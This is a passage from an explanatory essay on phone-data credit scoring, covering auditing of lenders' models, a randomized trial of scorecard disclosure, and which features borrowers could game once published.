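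The auditor could also test the argument for secrecy. The lender would publish its scorecard in randomly chosen towns, keep it secret in others, and compare repayment. If the trial randomized individual applicants and the scorecard didn't leak between groups, about 3,800 borrowers in each group would be enough to detect a rise in defaults from 10% to 12%. Randomizing by town would require more borrowers because towns differ from each other. A lender that has never run such a trial is guessing when it claims that disclosure would ruin its score.

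Auditing has practical limits. A bank that refitted 25 models every month would produce 300 versions a year, and a report on one of them might be out of date before anyone read it. Kenya's data protection office already struggles to enforce the rules it has. An auditor also can't spot errors that only the applicant would recognize. And if the auditor finds that battery level does predict default, the seller still has no reason they could answer. Auditors should therefore see the weights, but applicants should still get their reasons.

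### What disclosure would do to incidental signals

Gaming quickly makes a feature less predictive when people can change it easily and the change does nothing for their ability to repay. If the lender published the invented scorecard, some of its four features would lose much more predictive value than others.

Calls with unknown numbers would probably be the first feature to stop predicting repayment, because saving a customer's number takes a few seconds. Within weeks, the feature would mostly measure who had heard that it counted. Battery level would remain useful a little longer, because a power bank costs money. Outgoing calls cost airtime every week, which limits how many extra ones people make. People could raise their count of mobile-money days with circular transfers, but some would respond by keeping more of their earnings in the wallet, which would leave them better able to repay.

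So publication would most weaken the two features that took the most points off the seller's score relative to the average applicant. A lender that says it must hide the battery rule because people would start charging their phones concedes that battery level predicts repayment only while applicants don't know it counts. That makes battery level a weak basis for a refusal, and a lender that had to name it in every notice would have good reason to drop it.

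Some incidental signals would survive disclosure. The day-to-day variation in a person's texts is very hard to change, and so is their phone model if they can't afford a new phone. A lender that dropped battery level because of disclosure could use phone model instead, which is harder to game because it tracks how much money people have. Poor applicants would then lose points for something they could see on the notice but could not afford to change.
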